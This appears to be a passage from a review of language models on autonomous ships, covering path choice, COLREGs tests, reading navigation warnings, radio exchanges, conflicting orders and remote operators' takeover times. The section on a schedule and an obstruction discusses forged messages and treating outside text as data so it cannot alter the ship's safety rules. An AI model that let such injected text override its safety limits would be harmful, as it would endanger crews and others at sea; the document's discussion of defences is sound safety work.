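An operator who reads an accurate description may assume that the path is also sound. The results give little support for that assumption, so developers need to test the choice of path separately.

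### On the water

The researchers simulated the fire scenes to see whether GPT-5's choices would take the boat away from the flames. The fires stayed still and the boat moved at 1 knot. After 60 seconds, GPT-5's choices left the boat 3.5 metres further from the fire on average. The results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Keeping course brought the boat 4.3 metres closer on average, and keeping to starboard brought it 2.9 metres closer.

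One scene accounts for more than half of GPT-5's average gain in distance from the fire. In the other nine, the boat gained about 1.7 metres, which would hardly matter in a real fire. After the first 10 seconds, the boat was on average 0.3 metres closer to the fire than if it had held position, so holding position was slightly better for an operator who could take over that quickly. The simulation also leaves out wind and smoke, which could make a more distant position worse.

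The team then ran the whole sequence five times in a harbour, using a diver flag. They raised the alert by hand, so these runs did not test whether the system would notice the flag by itself. GPT-5 at the medium setting took about 30 seconds to answer. In the run the paper describes in detail, the model correctly identified the flag to starboard and chose a path to the left of it. The starboard rule would probably have taken the boat towards the divers.

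All five operators took control from the remote operations centre and brought the boat safely to a dock, though three had never driven a boat. Several were unsure whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. The runs show that the parts work together on a real boat, but not that the model made the boat safer, because there were no comparison runs in which the boat simply stopped.

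The 30-second wait was harmless for a small boat that started from rest. A ship at 12 knots covers about 185 metres in that time, and a large ship cannot hold position at will. Christensen and colleagues recommend a model that responds in under 10 seconds and reassesses the scene repeatedly, with a slower model as backup when there is time. They also suggest running models on board or in the operations centre. Semantic Lookout used models over the internet, so a ship that lost its connection could lose both the model and the remote operator.

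### Would newer models do better?

Newer models have superseded all ten in the study, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with their successors. *WaterVideoQA* (2026) is a more recent benchmark for autonomous vessels, but it is a different test. The scores above are therefore poor evidence of what current models can do, which may well include recognising more diver flags and answering faster.

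The study's set-up would limit its findings even with a better model. All 40 scenes came from one sheltered harbour, and the study did not cover night, rain, glare or hazards outside the camera's view. The simple rules it used for comparison were also much weaker than a real collision-avoidance system with radar.

A repeat would be most informative if it used real or staged hazards that are small and far away, included paths that turn or go astern, and reported the choices for each scene. It should also test the starboard rule on some scenes with the divers to starboard.

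## Can a ship judge the rules, warnings and orders it is given in words?

A ship has to deal with other messages in words besides a "keep out" board. The COLREGs are written rules. Hydrographic offices, which chart the sea, publish sailing directions that describe coasts and harbours, and authorities broadcast warnings of new dangers. Other crews call by radio, and people ashore send orders. On a crewed ship, the officer on watch reads or hears all of this and decides what to do. Some developers now want a language model, which learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, to do part of that work.

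The work consists of four tasks:

- understanding the text, including its abbreviations, times and positions
- applying it to the ship's present situation
- judging whether the sender has the authority to send it
- refusing or querying it when obedience would be unsafe

A system can succeed at any of these tasks and fail at the next. A model that can recite Rule 15 may still misjudge which side the other ship is on. It may carry out an order correctly even though the order came from a stranger, or obey an order from the ship's own company and run into shallow water.

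### Passing the officers' exam

In *Application of Large Language Models and Assessment of Their Ship-Handling Theory Knowledge*, Pei, He and colleagues (2024) gave 14 language models multiple-choice questions like those in China's theory exam for officers of the watch. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on the English questions, getting 700 of 814 (86%) right. GPT-4 came second with 75%, and the weakest model scored 42%. The exam's pass mark is 80% for steering and collision avoidance and 70% for other subjects. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

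GPT-4o scored only 61% on 706 Chinese questions, which is below either pass mark. Writing the instructions in English made almost no difference. The two sets contained different questions, so the Chinese set may have been harder. The researchers took both sets from public websites, so some of the questions and their answers may have been in the models' training data.

One of the published questions is about how a vessel should approach a traffic separation scheme, which is a set of one-way lanes for ships. The correct answer is to approach at as small an angle as practical. Under Rule 10 of the COLREGs, that is right for a ship joining a lane from the side, but a ship crossing the lanes should do so as nearly as practicable at right angles, which was another of the options. The question doesn't specify whether the vessel is joining or crossing, and a ship's software would need that information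 to choose the right angle. None of the questions included a picture or a traffic scene, so the test measures understanding and very little application.

Some models also failed to follow a simple instruction about answer format. Pei and colleagues told them to reply with a single letter, but Meta-Llama-3-70B produced about 140 tokens (words or parts of words) per English question, mostly unwanted explanation. A reader can ignore the extra text, but a control program built to read one letter may not be able to.

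### From the rule to the turn

Researchers can test whether a model applies the rules by letting it steer a simulated ship. In *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?*, Silwal and Dubey (2025) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude in five encounters, each involving several vessels. They wrote the instructions at three levels of detail, because a real ship may have more or less information, and ran ten trials under each condition. ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, while DeepSeek was sensitive to how clear the instructions were. All three struggled to make decisions that complied with the COLREGs. Turns that break the rules are dangerous even when they avoid a collision, because other crews don't expect them. Ten trials are also too few to reliably reveal rare failures. If a model failed once in 50 encounters, ten trials would miss the problem about 82% of the time.

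Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem, in *CORALL*, gave the language model a narrower role. Ordinary programs calculate each ship's range, bearing and closest approach and combine them into a risk score between 0 and 1. Once a second, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, receives these numbers with instructions based on the COLREGs. It returns a rule number, an action and a short explanation. The steering program uses only the direction from this reply, coded as +1 for starboard, −1 for port and 0 for holding course, and calculates the size of the turn itself.

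The simulated ship avoided a collision in all 22 Imazu cases, a standard set of encounters with one to three other ships. In a separate experiment on two of the cases, the model decided correctly 96.7% of the time in a head-on meeting and 85% of the time in an encounter with three ships. With less risk data, shorter instructions or a different way of ranking the ships, accuracy in the second case was 75–80%. The reported percentages are all multiples of one sixtieth, so each may be based on as few as 60 decisions. If so, the gap between 85% and 80% is three decisions.

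A ship can avoid every collision even when 15% of its model's decisions are wrong, because the model decides again a second later, before the ship has turned far. A mistake repeated for a minute would be much more serious. The accuracy figures don't show whether the mistakes were isolated or occurred several in a row.

In the published settings, the steering program gives the model's decision no weight until the other ship is within half a nautical mile. In the head-on case, the ships approach each other at a combined 35 knots, which leaves about 51 seconds. The model therefore has no means of acting in "ample time", even if it understands the phrase. Agyei and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the manoeuvres against the judgement of expert mariners.

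The model's explanations need checking too. In the head-on example, it received a time to closest approach of −9 seconds and a relative bearing of 180 degrees. By the usual conventions, the other ship had already passed and was directly astern. The model's answer was that the risk was critical and the ship must turn to starboard immediately under Rule 14. Agyei and colleagues treat this answer as correct, and they may be using different conventions. But their risk score ignores the sign of the time, so a ship that passed nine seconds ago is scored as no less urgent than one nine seconds away.

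It is also hard to tell how much the language model contributed, because the three decisions described in detail were all turns to starboard, and the researchers report no comparison with a program that always turns to starboard. The simulations used ideal sensor data and other ships that behaved predictably.

*Navigation-GPT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models. The smaller one proposes a manoeuvre. It was given extra training on 150,000 encounters, with decisions that experienced captains had refined and validated. A model about ten times as large reviews the proposal and makes the final decision. Ordinary programs fetch the sensor data and calculate the closest approach.

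In one simulated crossing, the other ship should have given way but held its course. Navigation-GPT first kept its own course, as Rule 17 requires, then turned to starboard once it was clear that the other ship would not act. Most of the algorithms in Burmeister and Constapel's survey did not handle that stage. But in a head-on meeting with a ship that failed to turn, the gap shrank to 0.16 nautical miles (about 296 metres), less than the length of the simulated 305-metre tanker. Ma and colleagues count this as a successful avoidance, but few tanker captains would want to pass that close.

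The researchers also tried a version of DeepSeek in the same role. Without the ordinary programs, it miscalculated the closest approach and kept avoiding ships it had already passed. With them it did much better, but in one run it reasoned as if a ship were to starboard when the ship was clearly described as being to port. In a crossing, that mistake reverses which ship has to give way. DeepSeek also took 58 seconds per decision, compared with 15 for Navigation-GPT. Ma and colleagues describe their runs one at a time and give no overall success rate, so readers can't tell how often either system fails.

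### A warning in the wrong place

In another set of runs, Ma and colleagues added a sentence to the ship's data saying that a large area of fishing nets had suddenly appeared to starboard. The small model still proposed a turn to starboard to avoid another ship. The larger model rejected the turn and advised slowing down or stopping, although nobody had programmed that response. With nets both ahead and to starboard, it advised a turn to port.

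This flexibility is the main attraction of language models, but the researchers had made the warning easy to use. It was true and current, and it gave the position of the nets relative to the ship. It also came from the people running the experiment, so there was no reason to doubt the sender.

A real navigation warning usually gives latitude and longitude, and often the period when it applies. It may also cancel an earlier warning. To use a warning, the software has to extract these details, plot the hazard on the chart and check whether the ship will be there while the warning is in force.

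A small slip in this process can put the hazard in the wrong place. Suppose a warning gives a latitude of "50-20.5N", meaning 50 degrees and 20.5 minutes north. A program that reads the figure as decimal degrees might store it as 50.205, which is 50 degrees and 12.3 minutes. The error is 8.2 minutes of latitude, or 8.2 nautical miles. The software could then steer the ship into the hazard even though it had described the hazard correctly in words.

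Scoring each detail separately can also make it hard to see how many warnings contain a mistake. If each warning has five details and the software gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 5% of warnings will contain at least one mistake.

The UK Hydrographic Office (UKHO) and Marine AI, a British maker of software for autonomous vessels, started a project on this problem in October 2025. According to Ship Technology, Marine AI planned to spend eight months adapting its language model to turn sailing directions and radio navigation warnings into structured data that its navigation software, GuardianAI, would act on. The project was to end with a demonstration at Plymouth in spring 2026 on Oceanus12, an uncrewed vessel.

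It is unclear whether the demonstration took place. The published accounts of the project date from its launch and contain no results. An interview in UKHO's *How AI can assist in hydrographic workflows* (May 2026) covers related work but does not mention the demonstration. A successful demonstration would need to show more than a boat reacting to a warning. It would be useful to know how many warnings the software put in the wrong place, how many it missed, and how often it changed course for one that no longer applied.

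The interview describes how language models extract information from Notices to Mariners, which are corrections to charts and other nautical publications. UKHO receives these from hydrographic offices around the world, often as PDFs with tables, descriptive passages and coordinates in many formats. Once the data is in a standard form, a program can compare it with other publications covering the same area. The interview includes no accuracy figures.

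Staff in an office can check a doubtful position against the original document before anyone relies on it. ADS's launch announcement for the more ambitious Marine AI project, *World-first research project launched in Plymouth*, describes vessels that respond to warnings "without waiting for human interpretation". This saves time when danger is close, but it also removes the person most likely to notice that an obstruction's position is wrong by 8 miles.

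Sailing directions contain advice that depends on circumstances, such as which approach to a harbour is safer in a strong wind, and much of it doesn't expire. The software has to decide whether the wind is strong enough for the advice to apply, just as it has to decide what "ample time" means in the COLREGs.

### Talking on the radio

Crews often use the radio to settle what the rules leave open. *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces* (Hodne and Skåden, 2022) cites a study of ferries near Ålesund, Norway, in which a significant number of evasive manoeuvres departed from the COLREGs. A crew can explain such a manoeuvre over the radio, but existing autonomous ships could not understand or join these conversations.

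Hodne and Skåden built a prototype that lets other navigators question an autonomous ship about its status, decisions and intentions. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, generated the ship's replies from a written description of the surroundings. The nine people who tried it were ship officers and operators of vessel traffic services, which monitor and guide ships near busy ports. The scenarios drew on real accidents, including the collision between the Scot Carrier and the Karin Høj.

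The participants felt that the conversation helped them understand the ship's situation, which is encouraging, but a fluent wrong answer can create the same feeling. If the ship replied that it would pass astern and then crossed ahead, the other crew would have been safer without the conversation. A stronger test would compare what navigators expected the ship to do with what it did.

Hodne, Skåden and colleagues propose the same kind of interface in a later article, *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, partly to relieve remote operators of radio calls. An operator who looks after several ships might otherwise spend much of the day answering routine questions. But those calls also keep the operator informed about the traffic, and an operator who has heard none of them will need longer to catch up when a difficult one arrives.

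The prototype was a web application intended to replace radio calls, so it avoided some of the problems of marine radio. With radio, a speech recogniser first has to turn a noisy signal into text, and a language model that receives only the text has no information about which words were unclear. If the recogniser gets 5% of words wrong, and the errors are independent, a 12-word message has a 46% chance of containing at least one error. Many errors are harmless, but a lost "not" reverses an instruction, and "one-five degrees" transcribed as "five-zero" turns a small course change into a very large one.

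Seafarers come from many countries, and most speak English as a second language. A speech recogniser may work well for one crew and badly for another whose accents were rare in its training data, so its average error rate is a poor guide to how well it will work on a particular ship. Developers should report errors separately for different groups of speakers, and for the words on which safety depends, such as numbers, ship names, "port" and "starboard".

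IMO's Standard Marine Communication Phrases, an agreed form of English, reduce the number of ways to say the same thing. Speakers pronounce numbers digit by digit and can begin a message with a marker such as "question", "warning" or "intention". Crews also use expressions such as "red to red", which means passing port side to port side, after the colour of a ship's port light. A language model may well interpret such an expression correctly where a program that searches for standard phrases would not. But the model may also misinterpret an expression it has rarely encountered and give no sign of uncertainty.

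The usual safeguard is to read the message back. The ship could answer, "I understand that we will pass port to port. Is that correct?" This can catch errors in recognition and interpretation if the other navigator listens to the reply. It does little good if the wrong ship is answering, which can happen because everyone on a channel hears the same call. It also adds a delay, and even 20 seconds matters a great deal when a collision is one minute away, though it hardly matters at 12 minutes.

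Answering questions is also easier than accepting proposals. If another crew asks the autonomous ship to pass starboard to starboard, the ship has to decide whether the proposal is safe and whether it is allowed to agree. Hodne and Skåden discuss whether other crews should be able to negotiate through the interface. A cautious first version could state the ship's intentions and pass any proposal to the remote operator.

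Marine AI has been developing a system for spoken exchanges at sea. Its trial began in 2025 with British defence funding and builds on an earlier proof of concept, according to SWZ|Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025). The Naval Architect's *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice* (2025) describes a plan for an Oceanus12 to communicate with two Royal Navy vessels near Plymouth and Portsmouth, the test ship Patrick Blackett and the uncrewed submarine Excalibur. Both reports describe plans and give no results. Naval crews who know about a trial will probably speak more carefully than the skipper of a fishing boat, so good results with them would need to be repeated in ordinary traffic.

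### A schedule and an obstruction

Orders from shore also raise the question of who is entitled to decide. Suppose an autonomous ship is travelling at 12 knots and has 24 nautical miles to go. The company's scheduling office orders it to arrive on schedule, in two hours. A minute later, the ship receives a navigation warning about an obstruction on its route, 6 miles ahead, with advice to stay a mile away.

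| Task | What the system has to establish | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Where the obstruction is, and whether "schedule" covers the route or only the arrival time | Reading minutes of latitude as decimals |
| Applying | That the obstruction is on the present route and the ship will reach it in 30 minutes | Checking the warning against an old route |
| Judging authority | Who sent each message, and what each sender may decide | Letting the scheduling office overrule the warning |
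| Refusing or querying | Whether any plan satisfies both messages, and how long the ship can wait for an answer | Asking when it is too late to turn |

The two messages may not conflict. If there is deep, clear water on one side, the ship can leave its route 3 miles before the obstruction, pass a mile away from it and return to the route 3 miles beyond. The detour adds about 0.36 miles, or less than two minutes, and the ship can still arrive on time by averaging 12.2 knots. The system should take the detour and report it, because a query would only add to the operator's work.

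Now suppose that shallow water on both sides rules out the detour. The only other channel branches off 3 miles ahead and adds 9 miles, which would make the ship 45 minutes late. No plan satisfies both messages, so the system should ask the remote operator immediately. The ship will reach the junction in 15 minutes, or about 30 if it slows to 6 knots. The query should include the original text of both messages, the position of the obstruction on the chart, the time left, and what the ship will do if nobody answers, which in this case should be to take the longer channel.

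The scheduling office can set the arrival time, but only the master, or an operator acting for the master, should be able to send the ship over a reported obstruction. The master may know that a salvage crew has just removed the obstruction, or that the ship is too deep for the other channel. *Developing HumanAutonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* quotes a principle from the draft MASS Code that a human master should be responsible for the ship and able to intervene when necessary, whatever its mode of operation.

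The scheduling office's order is genuine, and the office is entitled to send orders of this kind, so a system that checks only the sender's identity would obey. Human crews already have a convention for such cases in IMO's standard phrases. A sender who uses the marker "instruction" must have the authority to give one. The recipient must follow the instruction unless there are safety reasons not to, and must report any such reasons to the sender.

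Some messages will be false, by mistake or on purpose. A language model cannot tell from a message's wording who sent it, because anyone can imitate an official style. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a secure connection, a second official source or the ship's own sensors. The software should also treat text from outside the ship as information to assess, so that a message cannot change the ship's safety rules.

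A ship should treat an unconfirmed warning differently from an unconfirmed order. Heeding a false warning about the obstruction delays the ship by two minutes in the first version of the example and 45 in the second, whereas ignoring a true one could sink it. The ship has no such reason to obey an unconfirmed order. But it shouldn't stop for every unconfirmed warning, because then anyone with a radio could stop it.

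The models in the simulated encounters described above had to respond to traffic and hazards. None of the reported runs included an order that the ship should refuse, so the results do not show that a ship would refuse one reliably.

A suitable test would give the system each order in two situations, one where it is safe and one where it is unsafe. The test would have to count safe orders refused or queried as well as unsafe orders accepted, since a system that refused everything would catch every unsafe order. If one order in 500 is unsafe and the system queries 2% of the safe ones, the operator will receive about ten needless queries for every justified one, and may soon start confirming orders without reading them.

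### Checking the action separately

One proposal is to let the language model interpret the words while a separate program, the checker, limits what the ship may do. If the model orders a port turn across a cargo ship's bow, the checker calculates the closest approach, applies the COLREGs and blocks the turn. The checker doesn't read the message, so it blocks the turn whether the model misunderstood a rule, confused port with starboard or accepted a forged order.

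Existing designs only partly check the decisions their models make. The Semantic Lookout system let its vision-language model choose only among paths that another program had already checked for obstacles. Agyei and colleagues include a "decision validation" step that is meant to keep each decision safe and lawful, but they neither describe how it works nor test it separately. In Navigation-GPT, the larger language model makes the final check. It can catch some of the smaller model's errors, but it may misread the same description in the same way.

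The safety layer in the JaxNaviSim simulations prevented most of the learned policies' collisions, so a programmed check can help. But that layer dealt with other ships, and it had their positions. A warning in words may describe a hazard that appears in no other data, in which case the check has nothing to compare with the model's decision.

A checker that had only data on the positions of ships and the depth of the water would have approved the small model's turn to starboard, into the fishing nets. The larger language model prevented this. The checker will also approve a route straight over an obstruction if a language model places that obstruction 8 miles from its true position.

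Developers can reduce this risk by extracting the critical details twice. An ordinary program can read the coordinates and times from the original text and compare them with the language model's version. It can also reject impossible values, such as a position on dry land for a floating container. If the two versions disagree, the system should treat both positions as dangerous until a person has read the warning.

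The limits must also allow the right action. In CORALL, the model can choose only port, starboard or the present course. If there are nets to starboard and another ship to port, slowing down may be best, but the model cannot choose that. More options make the model more useful but also give the checker more to verify.

A sensible arrangement would let the language model add restrictions by itself but not remove them. It could close an area after a warning, but a person would have to confirm a message that reopened it. Most misunderstandings would then cause a delay rather than an accident. A mistaken closure could still force a ship into heavy traffic or make it stop in a busy lane, so the checker would have to test the detour as carefully as the original route. Only a person could decide to ignore a warning, and that person would have to be able to answer before the ship reached the obstruction.

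## Can a person ashore take over in time?

A remote operator can approve a detour or cancel a bad turn only while the ship still has room to manoeuvre. Whether the operator can act in time depends on the takeover time (the time from an alert to effective human control) and on how quickly the ship then responds. Published takeover times for ships range from about 20 seconds to several minutes, but some come from experiments and others from captains' memories.

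### From the alert to the turn

Suppose two ships are approaching each other head-on, each at 12 knots. The software on one of them cannot tell whether the other is turning, so it alerts an operator ashore. Five things then have to happen:

1. The operator notices the alert.
2. The operator works out which ship it concerns, what is ahead of that ship and what the software is already doing.
3. The operator decides what the ship should do.
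4. The operator takes control and orders a turn.
5. The ship responds.

The takeover time covers the first four steps. An operator can be fast at one step and slow at the next. For example, an operator may notice a loud alarm within a second or two, but if its message is only "navigation fault", they may spend the next minute finding out what is wrong. In their review, Zhang and colleagues found that remote operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

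The takeover time starts at the alert, so it leaves out any delay before the software recognises the danger.

### Why reliable automation makes this harder

An officer who has been steering for an hour knows which ships are nearby, which of them answered the radio and why the last course change was necessary. A supervisor who has watched software do the same work may know much less, because they did not need to remember it. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues write in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* that it is widely accepted that people supervise highly automated systems poorly. Their minds wander when a task does not need constant interaction, so they notice a problem later and then have more to catch up on.

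Better automation can make this worse. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice operators need for the rare occasions when they have to step in. If the software needs help once in 1,000 hours, an operator who watches one ship for 1,500 hours a year takes over once or twice a year. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable, the same operator takes over about once every seven years. Simulator exercises can maintain steering skills, but trainees know that something is about to go wrong.

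Veitch, Christensen and colleagues (2022) called their study of operators' perspectives on highly automated ferries *From captain to button-presser*. Pressing a button to start or confirm a manoeuvre takes far less knowledge of the wind, the traffic and the ship's handling than steering does. The operator may therefore have little of that knowledge ready when they have to take over the steering.

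Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people passively monitor simulated vessels for either 5 or 30 minutes before an incident. Monitoring time affected how bored they were, but boredom had only minor effects on how well they intervened. Half an hour is much shorter than a working shift, though, and people who volunteer for an experiment probably expect an incident, so the result is weak evidence about how well operators would intervene several hours into an uneventful night shift.

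### Measured times and remembered ones

Researchers have studied takeovers in cars much more than in ships. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. These figures are too low for a ship, because a remote operator may first have to find the right ship and bring up its cameras, while a driver already has the road in view and the steering wheel within reach.

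*Takeover time* (Shyshova, Gadhavi and colleagues, 2024) reports first experimental results on highly automated inland vessels. Wróbel and colleagues cite it and one other study for takeover times of around 20 seconds or more, but add that these figures assume the person taking over is already in the control room. Twenty seconds is therefore closer to a minimum than to a time a shipping company can count on.

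Veitch and colleagues gave participants either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Participants performed worse with the 20-second limit, so the extra time helped, but the experiment did not measure how long a takeover takes.

Each participant intervened twice, first when the automation detected a problem and handed over control, and then when the participant had to detect the problem. Half the conditions included a decision support system, and participants did worse without it. Experienced navigators and gamers both had useful skills, but neither group was better overall. Companies should be careful about recruiting gamers on this basis, because a short simulated incident may not require much seamanship.

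The experiment varied five factors, each with two settings: the participant's background, the monitoring time, the number of vessels, the time limit and the decision support. This gives 32 possible combinations for 32 participants. If the researchers spread people evenly across them, they could compare 16 people with 16 on any one factor, but only one person would have faced each combination of all five. The results are therefore more informative about each difficulty separately than about the combinations of difficulties that operators would face on a bad night.

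Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge, treating the ship as a system that runs by itself until the master has to step in. The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Some estimated up to 10 minutes for an emergency. The survey did not measure actual times, and the estimates had almost no correlation with experience.

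The masters also described their most stressful call. On average, they remembered having 8.1 minutes to avert the danger and taking 3.1 minutes to arrive and understand it. That left five minutes for the decision, the order and the ship's response. These averages don't show whether any calls came too late. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that some did, because even very experienced captains found collision avoidance the most stressful reason for a call.

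These estimates include the master's walk to the bridge, which a remote operator at a console does not have to make. But the master can perceive the ship's motion and surroundings directly, and an officer on the bridge can explain the problem. Nobody has measured how far these differences cancel out. A company that planned for 20 seconds would be assuming that almost everything goes well. Allowing a few minutes would be safer for any situation more complicated than a single ship ahead.

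### How far the ships travel

Two ships meeting head-on, each making 12 knots, close at 24 knots, or 12.3 metres per second. The distance between them shrinks by 247 metres in 20 seconds, 741 metres in 60 seconds and 2 nautical miles in 5 minutes.

The ship then has to turn. IMO's standards for manoeuvrability allow a ship to travel up to 2.5 times its own length before a 10-degree rudder order changes its heading by 10 degrees. For a 300-metre ship at 12 knots, that is 750 metres, or about two minutes. In an emergency, an operator can order more rudder but will also want to turn more than 10 degrees, so two minutes is a reasonable rough allowance for a slow ship.

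Suppose the operator wants a gap of half a nautical mile and turns 30 degrees to starboard. This calculation assumes that the other ship holds its course, because the operator cannot rely on it to turn as Rule 14 requires. At equal speeds, the gap is the distance between the ships when the turn takes effect, multiplied by sin 15°, or about a quarter of that distance. The ships must therefore still be 1.93 miles apart at that point. The alert has to come at that distance plus 0.8 miles for the two-minute response and the distance closed during the takeover.

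| Takeover time | Distance closed during the takeover | Distance apart needed at the alert | Time left before a collision at the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 247 metres | 2.9 nautical miles | 7 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 741 metres | 3.1 nautical miles | 8 minutes |
| 2.9 minutes | 1.2 nautical miles | 3.9 nautical miles | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2 nautical miles | 4.7 nautical miles | 12 minutes |

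With a 20-second takeover, the ship needs nearly all the distance in the third column, whoever gives the order. A fast operator cannot make up for a late alert. If the alert comes when the ships are one mile apart, a 20-second takeover and a two-minute response leave them about 120 metres apart, less than half the ship's length.

Ship size and speed change these numbers a great deal. A small ferry can stop or turn within seconds, so the takeover time matters more than the ship's response. A faster ship travels farther during the takeover. Nine of the masters in the survey said they would need 5 minutes in an emergency, and Wróbel and colleagues calculate that a container ship at 18 knots would travel 1.5 miles in that time, not counting the other ship's movement.

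### What the operator needs to see

Better information can help an operator understand the situation faster, but many alarms seem to provide it poorly. When asked about their most stressful call, 27 of 37 masters rated the junior officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective. Eleven called the alarms ineffective. Most alarms only signal that something is wrong. A master can also ask an officer what has changed in the last five minutes, but an operator taking over from software on a ship with nobody aboard cannot.

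Christensen and colleagues found similar problems when five people took control of their research boat just after its software began a fallback manoeuvre. One screen showed the alert and a written explanation, and another showed a map with the boat's predicted path. People who concentrated on the camera view often missed details on the map, including how long ago the software had detected the hazard. They asked for the path to appear on the camera picture so they would not have to look back and forth.

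They also found the text too long to read while acting. The model can write up to 45 words, which take 11 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, more than half of a 20-second takeover. The researchers recommend shorter text and a permanent indication of whether the software or the person has control.

An operator may see what the software is about to do and still not know why. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive explanations, which give a reason for choosing one manoeuvre over another. Like the cost-based planner described earlier, the planner in the study picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total cost. A program then compares that manoeuvre with an alternative, finds the cost on which the chosen one has the greatest advantage, and states it in a short sentence.

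Suppose the planner gives these scores to three options for the northbound ship in the earlier crossing:

| Option | Collision risk | COLREG penalty | Course change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 30 degrees to starboard | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Hold course | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Turn 30 degrees to port | 10 | 40 | 5 | 55 |

The starboard turn's main advantage over holding course is a lower collision risk, so the explanation would give the distance at which the ships pass. Its only advantage over the port turn is a lower COLREG penalty, so the explanation would name the rule. The operator gets one relevant reason each time without reading the whole table.

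The method considers only the costs on which the chosen manoeuvre is better. In the example, it would never mention that holding course avoids a course change. That omission is trivial here, but an operator deciding whether to reject a manoeuvre also needs to know its disadvantages. The explanation also relies on the same picture of the traffic as the manoeuvre. If the detector has missed a kayak to starboard, the method will still give a clear explanation for a dangerous turn. The researchers' simulations avoided this problem by giving the planner perfect knowledge of the other vessels' positions.

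Four experienced officers watched videos of four encounters and decided whether to accept the software's proposal. They generally found that the software's explanations helped them understand its reasoning, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. Their answers also suggested that reading the explanations could add to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in a simple head-on meeting because the planned route was clear enough on the map. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

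No measurements support either view, because the officers could pause and rewind the videos. Four people are also too few to show how common each view is, and Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may be due to novelty. The simulated vessel was an 8-metre boat, so the study provides little evidence about the long delays of a large ship.

In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four officers rejected the proposed manoeuvre. They wanted to radio the other crews and arrange a different one, even though it would depart from the COLREGs. A clearer explanation would not have replaced that conversation, which also takes time.

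Jose and colleagues suggest giving explanations on request. Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates the operator's state and adjusts how much it explains. Either could reduce unnecessary reading, but an operator who does not suspect a problem will not ask for an explanation, and an estimate of someone's workload can be wrong at a critical moment. The display should probably always show the ship's course, the hazard and who has control, with only the explanations optional.

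### One operator, several ships

A company saves little on crew if each ship without seafarers needs its own full-time operator ashore. The argument for giving one person several ships is that each ship will rarely need help. An operator with more ships also takes over more often, so they get more practice and may be less bored.

The evidence so far is discouraging but thin. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis, points to a lack of research on how many vessels one person can monitor. It divided 13 participants into groups of only four or five, which watched one, three or six vessels. Christensen and colleagues told participants to imagine being responsible for ten ferries, but the trial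 involved only one boat and one incident. Staff also brought each participant to the controls after the boat had started its manoeuvre, so the trial did not test whether someone busy with nine other ferries would notice the alert.

Simultaneous alarms increase faster than the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs the operator once a day on average, for 15 minutes, and the alarms are independent. With three ships, a second alarm will arrive during about 2% of interventions, or once every 16 days. With ten ships, a second alarm will arrive during about 9% of interventions, and because there are also more interventions, this will happen almost once a day. Overlaps increase about fifteenfold while the fleet slightly more than triples, because the number of pairs of ships rises from 3 to 45.

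Real alarms are not independent, because fog can affect every ship in the same strait, and sister ships with the same software can all misjudge the same situation. An operator who can handle ten unrelated alarms in a day may be unable to handle three in one minute. In their study of the demands of future remote centres for electric vehicle ferries, Man and Persson list floods of alarms and switching between vessels among the difficulties.

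The second alarm also takes longer to deal with, because the operator has to leave the first ship in a safe condition and then work out what is happening on and around another, which may be in different weather and handle differently. Memory of the first ship can interfere. For example, an operator who has just turned one ship to port to clear a shoal is more likely to repeat the order wrongly on another ship if its screen looks similar.

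A centre can reduce the risk by having someone free to take the second alarm. According to Marine Link, a centre in Duisburg, Germany, has three workplaces for skippers who control vessels remotely. A fourth is for a traffic controller, who the skippers can turn to and who also monitors the vessels in the background. This staffing gives up part of the saving but makes supervising several ships much more plausible. It would still not cover an event that affects the whole fleet at once.

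The need for help varies so much over a voyage that a fixed limit, such as "three ships per operator", would be too simple. Companies should base the limit on the busiest few minutes they expect, not on the average number of alarms per day, and lower it when several ships approach port together.

### When the link is slow or lost

A delayed link gives the operator an old picture and delays the ship's response to each order. If the picture and the order each take one second, the ships in the head-on example close another 25 metres. The delay hardly matters at three miles, but it matters more beside a quay, where an operator who sees no response may order more thrust and then find that both orders have taken effect. The display should show how old the picture is, because a frozen view of calm water looks much like a live one.

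If a ship's data connection fails completely, nobody ashore can take over. Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, studied this risk on inland vessels for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch waterways agency. They consider such a failure a critical concern unless someone shows otherwise. They conclude that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an automatic mode that can hold a safe position or track.

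Their report is mainly about vessels that a person steers from shore. A ship whose software can navigate can continue by itself when the connection drops, but that helps little if the operator was taking over because the software could not handle the situation. If the link worked 99.5% of the time and its failures were unrelated to emergencies, one attempted takeover in 200 would fail for lack of a connection. The true share could be higher, because a fire or a loss of power can both cause an emergency and disable the antenna.

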